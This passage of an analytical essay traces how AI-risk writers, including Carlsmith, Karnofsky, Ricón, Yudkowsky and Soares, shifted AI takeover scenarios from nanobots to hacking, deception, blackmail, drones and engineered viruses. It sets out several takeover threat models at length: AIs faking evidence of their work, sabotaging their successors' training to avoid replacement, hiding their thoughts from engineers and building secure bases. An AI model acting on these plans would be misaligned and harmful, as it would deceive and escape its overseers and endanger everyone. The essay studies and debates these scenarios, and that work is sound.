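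You can still expect to worry more later without making a mistake. In an example Carlsmith took from Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. You can't adopt the 10% now, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero.

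A LessWrong reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* objected to Carlsmith's claim that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth. Someone drifting down a river grows calmer with each mile that passes without a waterfall, but if the waterfall is at the very end, they have been moving away from the truth the whole way. Yudkowsky's nanobot attack would be like this, because nothing looks wrong until everyone dies.

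Carlsmith had made fun of that feature of the story, writing "The nanobots, from the bloodstream, in the parlor, Professor Plum", in the style of a Cluedo solution. He complained that some believers count alarming news as confirmation but take no comfort in good news. He accepted that some dangers might give little warning, but thought people should expect some clues and look hard for them.

By his own standard, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate had been too low. He had put a 65% chance on powerful AI systems being possible by 2070 and a 5% chance on catastrophe, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems were possible. When he imagined facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He became more worried without a new theory of how the machine would attack, and suggested that he should perhaps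 just say "oops" about the old number.

### Did ridicule influence him?

Carlsmith finished the report two years before the mockery of 2023, and about five months before the first known use of "diamondoid bacteria". He had come across earlier mockery, because he cites Cegłowski's 2016 talk in his footnotes. But he cites it for the objection that plenty of intelligent humans have no great hunger for power. Carlsmith answered that few people bother to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Cegłowski's jibe about people who believe in nanotechnology may also have influenced him, though he never said so.

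The reasons he did give are similar to Christiano's. He emphasized extremely rapid progress and a single AI taking over the world less than some earlier writers did, and he wanted an argument that people could dispute one premise at a time.

Carlsmith also noted that in 2019 the writers Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had shifted. He saw some of this too, but thought the basic argument had stayed much the same. Any shift the three had noticed was already under way four years before the TIME op-ed.

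The essay came out after the laughter at the White House, but before at least three of the four jibes at nanobots in the earlier table. The feelings it describes go back to the 2010s, so the 2023 jokes didn't cause them. Carlsmith wrote about nanobots as an image he had picked up from the people around him, so his 2021 list probably didn't replace a nanobot scenario of his own. When he imagined in 2023 what might finally alarm a sceptic, he mentioned new drones and AI-run laboratories, which both fit his 2021 list.

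Carlsmith sometimes found even a takeover without nanotechnology far-fetched. On some days he couldn't see how things would go well, but on others, he wrote, the idea that AIs would deceive everyone and then "rise up all at once in a coup" sounded "pretty specific". That idea is close to one of Christiano's scenarios, so replacing nanobots with a more familiar weapon would have removed only some of his doubts.

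Carlsmith thought that social pressure affects what people are willing to believe. He suspected that embarrassment and concern for status keep people from changing their minds more than respect for consistency does, and he asked readers not to make fun of anyone who changes their mind. He was thinking mainly of sceptics who come to worry about AI, and he didn't apply the point to advocates choosing their examples.

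Another reason to avoid vivid stories about everyone dying is that making doom feel real isn't always good for people, as Carlsmith warned. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, described how coming to feel such beliefs as well as hold them can harm a person.

Carlsmith discussed gut feelings and abstract models again in *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 22 June 2023. Torres's article on nanobots appeared eight days later. Carlsmith had already been writing about hacking, drones and human helpers for two years, so he began using those examples before the article or later mockery could have influenced him.

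## Did Holden Karnofsky choose ordinary means to avoid sounding absurd?

At the start of his main text on AI takeover, Holden Karnofsky said he expected many readers to find the idea ridiculous. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, and had once doubted that AI was important or risky. The disbelief he expected affected how he argued, but the weapons he gave the AIs follow mostly from an assumption about how clever they would be.

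Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He wrote that many people accept that humans might misuse AI but find the idea of AI itself going to war with humans "comical and wild". He wanted to make that idea "feel more serious and real".

Karnofsky made his scenario easier to consider by postponing the question of why AIs would attack, not by softening the outcome. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow them, and then to think about who would win. He admitted that even this would feel "wacky" to some people. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he compared the result to the *Terminator* films without the time travel or the human victory.

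### Doing without superintelligence

Karnofsky began with the older argument, which he took mainly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence could design better versions of itself, hack software worldwide, manipulate people, get rich quickly, out-plan everyone, and develop weapons cheap and powerful enough to beat human armies. He expected many readers to find this convincing and told them they could skip ahead.

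Karnofsky wrote the next part for everyone else, arguing that AIs with roughly human abilities would also be dangerous because there could be so many of them.

Nanobots belong to the older argument, and Karnofsky mentioned nanotechnology only in a footnote to it, which links to a "Nanotechnology blue box" on the popular blog Wait But Why. So he knew the idea and was willing to link to it, but he didn't explain it himself. In another footnote, he said he had removed a "speculative, illustrative possibility" because it wasn't in good enough shape. He didn't say what it was, and nothing suggests that it involved nanobots.

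### Three hundred million copies

The argument from numbers relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated, partly by comparison with the brain, how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036.

1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations.
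2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work by one copy.

If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies of the AI at once for the next year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

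These figures are very uncertain, but the conclusion can hold even if they are fairly far off. Karnofsky assumed that running each AI would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to hers would cut the population to about 30 million, still more than 100 times the staff of Google. He noted that using all her central assumptions would make the population larger, because they also imply a training run that uses more computing power.

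He called the 300 million copies a starting point. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or financial trader. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the computers they had. He thought their number might quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky compared this to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the Internet. Yudkowsky had used a similar scenario in *That Alien Message*, but the humans in his parable win because they think so much faster than the aliens. Karnofsky's attackers think at about our speed, so readers need to assume less about what intelligence can do.

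When Karnofsky reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Cold Takes asked where the computing power would come from, since a developer that rents its servers might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. Someone replied that a developer with twice the resources needed for training could run a huge number of copies, and that a system that had just proved valuable would probably attract the extra money. This seems right, though it means the AI population might take a while to appear.

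### A headquarters for the AIs

The obvious defence against 300 million AIs is to unplug them. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for them, because humans could attack or shut down the few places with most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. He suggested several ways to get one:

- The AIs recruit human allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them better after the takeover. The allies rent land and servers in their own names.
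- They find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them. They then fake the evidence of their work, so that the company believes they are making it money.
- If people already let AIs operate drones and other military equipment, the AIs use it to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government.

From the headquarters, the AIs could trade on financial markets, buy more computers, build robots, hack other people's military equipment and develop bioweapons and other weapons. They might hide underground or split up between many sites. Authorities who found them might hesitate to attack, as they do with some small, well-armed countries. Meanwhile, AIs elsewhere would mostly behave themselves, like people who hate their government but wait for a revolution that might succeed. Karnofsky cited Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a fuller account of this kind of scenario.

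Karnofsky didn't think humans could solve the problem by running only a few AIs. That would leave plenty of computing power unused, which Carl Shulman called "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could hack some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and start making money. Outsiders might see only a small finance firm renting computers.

Every means on his list already exists or is close to something that does. But the plan depends on the AIs cooperating, which he had assumed at the outset. A forum reader asked why anyone should expect AIs to coordinate, since even a small difference in their goals might end the cooperation. The reply was that the question was outside the post's scope, but that cooperation seemed reasonably likely if developers trained all the AIs in similar ways. If the AIs didn't cooperate, or if many sided with humans, counting all 300 million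 as one army would be a mistake.

### Ricón's objections

José Luis Ricón examined Karnofsky's arithmetic in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk published on his blog, Nintil, in August 2022. He agreed with Karnofsky's conclusion but thought the estimated number of AI copies was far too high, because Karnofsky had counted arithmetic operations and ignored memory.

Ricón illustrated this with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He assumed that OpenAI had trained it on 1,024 graphics chips. Based on computing power alone, those chips could run about 125,000 copies at once. But each copy needs 350 gigabytes of memory, and each chip has at most 32. The chips have at most 32,768 gigabytes in total, enough for about 90 copies.

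This objection is serious, but it probably goes too far in the other direction. Ricón treated each copy of the model in memory as one worker, but companies routinely use one loaded copy for many conversations at once. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, so the true number of workers would lie between his two figures. Ricón also allowed that developers might shrink the models and fit in perhaps 100 times as many.

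His correction from 125,000 to 90 is a reduction of about 1,400 times. If it is right and applies equally to the system Karnofsky imagined, there would be roughly 200,000 AIs instead of 300 million. That is the workforce of one very large company, so the AIs could no longer rely on sheer numbers. They would first have to spend some time making money and acquiring computers, and people might notice.

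Ricón didn't think this would save humanity, because he thought one capable system was enough to threaten it. He asked readers to imagine that everyone at Google could communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster than a normal person. He argued that such a company could threaten the human race, given enough time. His scenario requires fewer AIs than Karnofsky's, but they have to be more capable.

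Ricón also doubted that an escaped AI could spread to ordinary computers, since the model would be too big for them. It would need large data centres, and he thought their owners had fairly good security. Shulman, who had also discussed Karnofsky's post with Karnofsky before publication, read Ricón's essay in draft and disagreed. He thought an AI could spread itself over many machines and run somewhat more slowly, or take over part of a data centre without the owners noticing.

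Ricón was much more explicit than Karnofsky about why he left out nanobots. He wrote that people often don't take AI risk seriously because the scenarios contain "sci-fi" elements, such as an AI that develops advanced nanotechnology overnight. He quoted the nanobot passage from *AGI Ruin* and then a 2013 LessWrong comment that called such talk "needlessly science-fictional". He said most people would rather keep thinking that AI risk is fake than have to read Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

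He therefore assumed that advanced nanotechnology was impossible and that AIs couldn't greatly improve themselves or be more persuasive than the best human con artist. In one of his scenarios, an AI steals someone's identity, sets up a company online, and poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It hires an assistant to go to meetings and fakes extra colleagues on the company's chat system so the staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done.

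Ricón's example is good evidence that some writers left out nanobots to persuade more people, and did so before the mockery of 2023. But he also thought his version was more likely than one in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and builds nanobots. He acknowledged, though, that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he wasn't sure that even a very clever AI could design good robots without trial and error.

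### What Karnofsky told interviewers

Karnofsky explained more fully why he preferred to argue from human-level AI after the mockery had started. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is an interview published on 31 July 2023 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy funds. He said that a vastly superhuman AI might instantly see how to make "all these super weapons and conquer the world", but that nobody knows whether it could. He told anyone who doubted it to "just forget about it", because he could make the whole case for worrying about AI without assuming it would ever be smarter than a human.

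Concerns about superintelligence might be real, he added, but "they're not always necessary, and they can sideline people". Leaving out unnecessary concerns makes sense logically, because an argument with fewer doubtful assumptions is stronger, whoever is listening. His remark that they can "sideline people" is the closest he comes to saying that he avoided exotic abilities because of how people react to them.

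The host, Rob Wiblin, spoke more directly about the audience, saying that many people "get off the boat" because they don't believe in superintelligence. He partly blamed himself and others who had tried to raise the alarm. Karnofsky was developing safety standards for AI companies at the time, and was trying to find out which parts of the case for those standards "are and are not resonating with people".

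He seemed less worried about sounding odd himself. In the same interview he said that AIs might let humans live after a takeover because they suspected they were in a simulation, or because of a kind of trade with beings in another part of the universe. He called some of these reasons "kind of wacky". He had also written on his blog about "digital people", computer simulations of humans that might deserve human rights.

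By July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. When Wiblin asked how hard an AI takeover would be, Karnofsky thought that AIs at different companies might have trouble coordinating, but that humans would be in "a whole tonne of trouble" if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

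Karnofsky then described what he would do as an AI that wrote everyone's code but couldn't yet "do total magic". Ideally, he would just be helpful and honest while people gave him more and more responsibility, until he ran so much of the world that humans had already lost. Wiblin objected that the company might replace the AI with a new model before then. Karnofsky agreed, and said the AI might therefore secretly interfere with the training of its successors to make them loyal to it, or sabotage research that could expose it. It could also befriend people and complain that companies treat AIs unfairly, until it had a political movement to defend it.

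Karnofsky said that his stories "feature bioweapons a lot less" than others he had read. He thought a bioweapon would be one of the worst choices for an AI at this stage, unless it was far deadlier than any known pandemic. It wouldn't give the AI control of anything, and it would make everyone furious and alert to the danger, so people might shut the AI off or at least trust it with less.

Karnofsky had included bioweapons on his list in 2022, but the two accounts don't really conflict, because the AIs in the earlier one already have a protected headquarters when they develop such weapons, while those in the later one still depend on people's trust. Even if he did change his mind about bioweapons, the reason he gave was tactical, and most people find bioweapons quite believable. He also didn't expect his new stories to impress anyone. When Wiblin said that all such scenarios might look daft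 in hindsight, Karnofsky replied that everyone would "probably look somewhat silly".

### Would he have chosen the same means anyway?

Ricón's reply shows that Karnofsky's post was out by early August 2022, more than seven months before Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME, so the jokes of 2023 can't have influenced it. Earlier disbelief did, because he wrote in his opening that people found a war between humans and AIs comical. He didn't mention nanobots there, and replacing them with drones would do little to persuade a reader who laughs at the war itself. That may be why he spent more effort on showing that the AIs would be numerous enough to win than on making any particular weapon believable.

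Most of Karnofsky's list followed from his assumption that the AIs were no cleverer than people. AIs with human abilities and no bodies couldn't invent nanobots in a week and would have to do what capable people do over the Internet, such as hiring, trading, hacking and lying.

His assumption doesn't exclude nanobots, however. Three hundred million AI scientists could do a great deal of research, and Kokotajlo later argued that a million superintelligences might well build a nanofactory. Karnofsky's AIs also develop advanced weapons, and his example was bioweapons. If a wish to sound sensible affected any choice of weapon, it was probably this one. But he may have thought that bioweapons would come sooner, since GiveWell's 2015 review of nanotechnology would have given him little reason to expect that technology soon.

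He also had reasons unrelated to ridicule for emphasising the number of AIs. He had already written a series of blog posts about explosive economic growth. Their central argument was that AIs would have ideas that make AI more efficient, allowing people to run more AIs, which would have more ideas. A takeover by an enormous AI workforce is a natural extension of this. In 2023 he said he got much of the substance of his views on AI from experts such as Christiano and Shulman, who were already describing takeovers without nanobots.

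There is no sign that Karnofsky ever used a nanobot scenario himself, so he had none to abandon. He made essentially the same argument in July 2023 as he had the year before, despite the mockery in between. Without the ridicule, he would probably have listed much the same means, but he might not have felt the need to write a separate post showing that AIs could win without superintelligence.

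## How did Yudkowsky change his own example?

Yudkowsky has changed his example twice. In 2023 he stopped calling the machines "diamondoid", and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a takeover story in which nanotechnology appears only near the end. He still expects a superintelligence to build something like the old nanobots. He is the clearest case on record of an advocate changing his example, because he had told the nanobot story for years, which Christiano, Carlsmith and Karnofsky had not, and because he gave reasons for both changes.

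### A new name for the bacteria

Yudkowsky announced the first change on 8 November 2023, in a comment under titotal's investigation of diamondoid bacteria. He wrote that he had "mostly shifted" to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for carbon arranged as in diamond.

In other words, people who heard "diamondoid" asked how anyone would build a diamond atom by atom, a question titotal had just written several thousand words about. The verb "panic" suggests that Yudkowsky thought they were overreacting. He chose a word that he hoped wouldn't raise the question, but he didn't claim that anyone had found a pathway or say that he had become less worried about the machines.

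In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons. Diamond is full of these bonds, but so are many other materials, so the new phrase let Yudkowsky claim strong bonds without claiming diamond. This was a sensible but limited retreat. Kokotajlo, defending the scenario in the same thread, had also given up on diamondoid as the likely material.

Other readers criticised the old name, without ridiculing it, because Yudkowsky had invented it. Titotal guessed that he had meant it as poetic licence, to make the nanobots more vivid, and called coining such terms "extremely unwise". One commenter had "long loathed" the phrase since finding out where it came from. Another, Andrew Clough, defended it by saying that English speakers can add "-oid" to almost any noun to mean something similar, so a beanbag might be a "chairoid". Titotal replied that chemists had been using "diamondoid" in their own sense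 since the 1960s.

Yudkowsky had started changing his example before the November comment. In September, titotal noticed that he seemed to have already dropped "diamondoid". Yudkowsky had used the replacement in April, while taking questions after a talk at the TED conference, when he asked whether an AI could build its own synthetic biology or "blow straight past that to covalently bonded equivalents of biology". He told the audience that static cling holds proteins together, and that the parts of these new machines would be held together much more tightly.

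Yudkowsky gave the TED answer two months before Torres's article on nanobots and five months before titotal's. He had already been drawing the contrast behind it, between weakly bound proteins and strong covalent bonds, for about fifteen years. He may have relied on the phrase more after titotal's post, but he didn't invent it in response.

### Ordinary bacteria have covalent bonds too

In a reply collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, titotal called the new term "significantly worse" than the old one, pointing out that covalent bonds are the most common bonds in organic chemistry and that every existing bacterium has them "in ridiculous abundance". Readers who looked up "diamondoid" could at least find the research on mechanosynthesis, while looking up covalently bonded bacteria would lead them only to ordinary bacteria.

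Titotal explained the problem in a December article on Yudkowsky's chemistry. Every link in a protein's chain is a covalent bond, but a mixture of mostly weaker forces holds the chain in its folded shape. These include hydrogen bonds, attractions between charged parts, and the very weak van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky compared to static cling. Some proteins also have covalent bridges between sulphur atoms that hold the folds in place.

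By titotal's figures, breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond and 0.4 to 4 for a van der Waals attraction. So Yudkowsky was right that something much weaker than a covalent bond often holds a protein in shape, but wrong to talk as if biology did without covalent bonds.

Titotal thought such mistakes were damaging because anyone with a background in chemistry or biology who heard "covalently bonded equivalents to biology" would probably dismiss whatever came next, while people who never check scientific claims would keep listening. If that's right, Yudkowsky had replaced a phrase that put off people who looked it up with one that could put off anyone who remembered school chemistry.

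Yudkowsky replied by asking why flesh is weaker than diamond when both contain bonds between carbon atoms. He answered that a structure breaks at its weakest link, so one made of steel beams joined with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape. Likewise, the covalent bonds along a protein's chain don't help much if the load falls on the folds. A computational protein engineer in the discussion thought the static-cling line was factually false but a good analogy. A protein-like molecule that relied on covalent bonds for its shape as well as its chain would probably keep working in more heat and in more kinds of liquid.

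The tape argument has a problem, because weak bonds add up. With enough tape, the steel would break first. Bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), gave the example of wood, where strong cellulose fibres touch over such a large area that the weak attractions between them can carry the load. Engineers use the same principle when they set carbon fibres in epoxy. The organic chemist who checked titotal's article made the point with Kevlar and collagen, where a long strand pulled from the bulk material snaps before it slides free, which means its covalent bonds break before the weak bonds holding it in place.

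Bhauth also doubted Yudkowsky's view that diamond was the ideal material. Large pieces of any material usually break because cracks spread through them, at loads far below the limit set by the individual bonds. Thin films of synthetic diamond broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, and carbon fibre is stronger, cheaper and more reliable. One of bhauth's readers answered that this matters less for a nanobot, because a designer who controlled the structure at that scale could keep cracks from spreading, and bond strength would then set the limit. That reply seems fair, but it assumes a control over atoms that nobody knows how to achieve.

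The part of the dispute most relevant to nanobots was about diamond bones. Yudkowsky thought animals might lack them only because evolution works by small steps, each of which must be useful by itself. He suggested that diamond-making enzymes might need three changes at once, which an engineer could easily make but natural selection could not. Bhauth, who had already argued in April that diamond's ingredients are too reactive for enzymes, called this very wrong. A biochemist suggested a route that enzymes might take, and bhauth explained that it is especially hard to attach a carbon atom to a fourth neighbour when the first three bonds can't move. The biochemist agreed that the reaction would be very hard for enzymes but still hoped a few routes might work.

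This was the missing pathway that had made people "panic". Yudkowsky had taken diamond out of the name, but he brought it up again as soon as he had to explain what the new name meant.

Yudkowsky withdrew one sentence, his claim that biology sticks to ionic bonds and static cling. He agreed that it was "badly put because lignin", a stiff material in wood with plenty of covalent bonds, and promised to "retire that one". He kept everything else. In the same exchange, he wrote that molecular machines a level above biology are possible and that they set a lower bound on how an uncaring intelligence could kill us. He said the attack would look like "everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second", almost word for word what he had written in *AGI Ruin* the year before.

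Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could explain this correctly to a general audience. Titotal did so in two sentences, explaining that proteins are long chains held in place by forces that are sometimes weak, whereas Drexler's machines could be dense crystals without weak links. The accurate version is hardly longer than the inaccurate one, so Yudkowsky can't justify his wording by saying he was writing for the public.

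It isn't obvious why bond strength should matter so much. One reader observed that humans can already make very strong materials but haven't gained a weapon that kills everybody as a result. Another pointed out that parasites get through flesh perfectly well. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machines have to copy themselves outdoors, reach nearly everyone, and then keep an AI running without people. Strong bonds might help with some of this, but knowing that the bonds are strong doesn't tell us how to do it.

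### Sable and the cancer plague

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its middle part is a story about Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. For most of the story, Sable works with things that already exist or nearly do.

In The Spectator's retelling of the opening, Sable runs on 200,000 chips and invents a private language that hides its thoughts from the engineers. After it escapes, it gathers followers in "AI cults" and pays organised criminals to work for it. It also arranges for a man to win money gambling, and he pays for a laboratory in a remote barn where Sable can work on robots and bioweapons.

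Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis* also describes Sable using scams, remote jobs, bribery and lobbying. Sable replaces a smaller model that Galvanic offers to the public, which gives it influence over millions of users. It sees other companies' AIs as a serious threat, so it corrupts their training runs and stirs up scandals about them.

Sable then designs a virus as its weapon, which gets out of a laboratory through a combination of manipulation and human error. The illness seems mild at first but later causes several kinds of cancer. Yudkowsky's older story about a mind-control virus also began with a contagious infection that nobody tried very hard to stop, so this part of his example has changed less than it might seem. The virus has a practical advantage over a weapon that kills everyone at once, because it weakens people's control while leaving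 the power stations and factories standing. Sable has meanwhile been pushing for more robots. This partly explains how an AI could manage without people before it has any nanotechnology.

Sable then turns to nanotechnology, building tiny factories that make tiny machines as strong as diamonds. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies. The word "diamondoid" no longer appears, but a reader of *AGI Ruin* would recognise the machines.

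The authors explained some of these choices on the book's website. *Part II*, a list of questions about the story, says they picked the setup "because it's plausible and easy to write". *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story an "especially slow and comprehensible" version of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the superintelligence of Chapter 9. The authors considered this "entirely plausible", but decided that in fiction, "going too quickly would have made the scenario feel less plausible".

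This is direct evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expected disbelief. They chose a slower story partly because readers would find it easier to accept, though they believed the faster one could well happen. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have, and a story that skipped to the end would have shown only one. Without the cults, the gambler and the virus, their story is quite close to the one Yudkowsky was telling in 2008.

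They thought that what readers find believable is a poor guide to what happens. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok identified itself as Adolf Hitler, and the company released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense. The authors remarked that people probably wouldn't have believed these events if they had happened to Galvanic.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares now say about nanotechnology

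The authors hedged least about the ending. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* opens by calling it their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They listed the speculative technologies in Chapter 9, including artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines, and insect-sized or smaller drones that carry botulinum toxin. For the boiling oceans, they cited a paper by Freitas on how self-copying machines might consume the living world.

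The online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* sets out the technical case. It starts with algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day, and works up to machines made of "materials like iron or diamond". Such machines could go through living cells as a lawnmower goes through grass, or they could drift through the air until nearly everybody had breathed one in, apart from people who had, for example, spent the last month in a submarine. A timer would then make all the machines simultaneously release botulinum toxin, which is lethal at a dose of a millionth of a gram.

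| Version | The weapon | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | "Diamondoid bacteria" that ride the jetstream and hide in the blood | All at once, on a timer |
| Yudkowsky's forum reply, December 2023 | Robots about a micron across, with stronger bonds than living things have | All "in the same second" |
| Online supplement, 2025 | Airborne machines that copy themselves and carry a toxin | Almost all at once, on a timer |
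| The Sable story, 2025 | A virus, followed by tiny machines and industry | Over a longer period, from cancer, famine and heat |

The first three versions are the same attack, and only the fourth is really different.

The December 2023 critics seem to have influenced the supplement, or at least Yudkowsky and Soares got some of the same points right. They acknowledged that proteins have covalent backbones, that sulphur bridges hold some of them together, and that diamond is fragile because it breaks all at once. But they kept the static cling comparison, still asked why animals didn't evolve diamond chainmail, and repeated Yudkowsky's claim that evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only three times. Bhauth had listed several other molecules that rotate, such as those that unwind DNA, and argued that rotation is uncommon in proteins mainly because it is seldom useful.

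Nanotechnology's role in the argument changed. In 2022 the nanobots were Yudkowsky's lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they had deliberately described a takeover in which the AI can't build things atom by atom, because a superintelligence could win without such an "utterly overwhelming technological advantage". They still thought the AI would most likely invent something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses".

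Sable's crime and disease have therefore replaced nanotechnology as the modest example, and nanotechnology is now closer to a forecast. This makes the main argument easier to defend, because a chemist could refute the nanobots without refuting the minimum scenario. But Yudkowsky now makes a stronger claim for nanotechnology in the supplement than he needed to in 2022, when he could say he was only illustrating a minimum.

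### How reviewers treated the new story

Reviewers still mocked the book. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called its warning urgent but not well developed, connected the book to Yudkowsky's past as a writer of fan fiction, and described the Sable chapters as a "near-future sci-fi scenario". The reviewer gave a joking "spoiler alert" and revealed that Sable kills humanity with a laboratory-made "mega-cancer". The joke was therefore about the virus, even though it was the less exotic of the two weapons.

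In the New Statesman, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) mocked Yudkowsky's "logorrhea" and credited Soares with curbing it. The subheading accused Yudkowsky of mixing up an old human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Choosing a different weapon for his example would not have done much to answer that accusation.

Other reviewers brought up Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, made the same charge in the opening paragraph, adding that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021 and had later hoped to build a superintelligence by about 2010. Torres described the new book as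 more "indefatigable doomsaying".

The charge about 2010 isn't quite accurate, because in the 1999 passage that titotal quoted, Yudkowsky was dating the invention, not the end of the world. The prediction was still badly wrong, and it let critics bring nanotechnology into reviews of a book whose main story makes little use of it.

Shariatmadari drew a much more generous conclusion than Torres did. He wrote that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a habitual predictor of doom, and "still be right". He warned readers that they had every incentive to disbelieve the book.

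Much of the serious criticism concerned steps that come before any weapon. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected to the authors' alarm at companies "growing" AI systems they don't fully understand, arguing that people grew food for thousands of years without understanding biochemistry. A New York Times opinion piece complained that the debate was stuck in theory and cited the book as an example of literature that relies on philosophy. Its writer preferred evidence of what AI systems can already do, such as hacking into a web server.

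In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) targeted the book because they could find no standard statement of the case for AI risk, and Yudkowsky was its central figure. They had an interest in the outcome, since critics say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. Their complaint that the stories are unfalsifiable applies at least as well to Sable as to the nanobots, because a story presented as one possibility among many is hard to prove wrong. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opened with a post that Torres had also brought up, in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fool's Day 2022.

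It is difficult to say whether the new story attracted less mockery than the old one would have, because a bestselling book gets more reviews than a forum post and this book's story ends with boiling oceans. But the ridicule followed much the same pattern as in 2023, when most of it was about extinction or Yudkowsky himself. Replacing the opening weapon addressed neither, and the book's title made the claim of extinction more prominent.

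### Why he changed it

Ridicule could have contributed to both changes, since the TED answer came a few weeks after the laughter at the White House. But that laughter wasn't about nanobots, and nearly all the mockery of nanobot scenarios came later in 2023. The later mockery could have affected the November comment and the book, but not the first public use of the new wording.

Yudkowsky said he adopted the new name because people kept raising a technical objection. He treated the objection as a problem with his audience and never said it had changed his mind about the machines. For the book, he and Soares explained that a fast story would feel less plausible. Neither explanation mentions embarrassment.

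Yudkowsky looks down on people who adjust their opinions to avoid scorn. In a later comment about forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, he accused Open Philanthropy of having "miraculously arrived" at opinions that balanced the contemptuous looks it would get from the people it cared about. Someone who thinks this way would resist social pressure, but if embarrassment did play a part in changing his example, he would be reluctant to notice it and unlikely to admit it.

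His behaviour fits the technical explanation better. He told forum readers that he had stopped giving journalists on-the-record quotes after bad experiences, but he answered a physicist's complaints about protein at length and withdrew a sentence in response. By September 2025 he was talking to reporters again. Asked about the book in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that humans have long disliked sounding alarmist. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he said, but someone had to describe what was happening. The magazine Arc saw the book as an attempt to put "a more mainstream face" on his predictions, which fits the Sable chapters but hardly the title.

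The second change also had ordinary literary reasons. A story in which everyone dies in the first chapter leaves little plot to develop, and readers can follow bribery and blackmail without knowing chemistry. Soares, a co-author, may have had his own preferences. Progress in AI had also made hacking and engineered viruses easier to believe.

Twelve years after the materials scientist who started *For FAI* in 2013 asked for roughly this kind of story, Yudkowsky wrote one in which an AI gains power through bribery, lobbying and recruitment. He hadn't changed his mind about the physics, but one of the reasons he gave for writing the story this way was how it would sound.

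## What scenarios have other advocates used since 2023?

Since 2023, other writers who warn about AI have mostly described it winning with engineered diseases, drones, hacking and robots, or have not specified a weapon. Nanobots still appear in one prominent scenario, AI 2027, but they don't kill anyone there. Writers who explain their choices mostly mention readers who doubt that an AI could defeat humanity at all, which is a much broader doubt than the chemists' doubt about diamondoid bacteria.

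### A deliberately boring takeover

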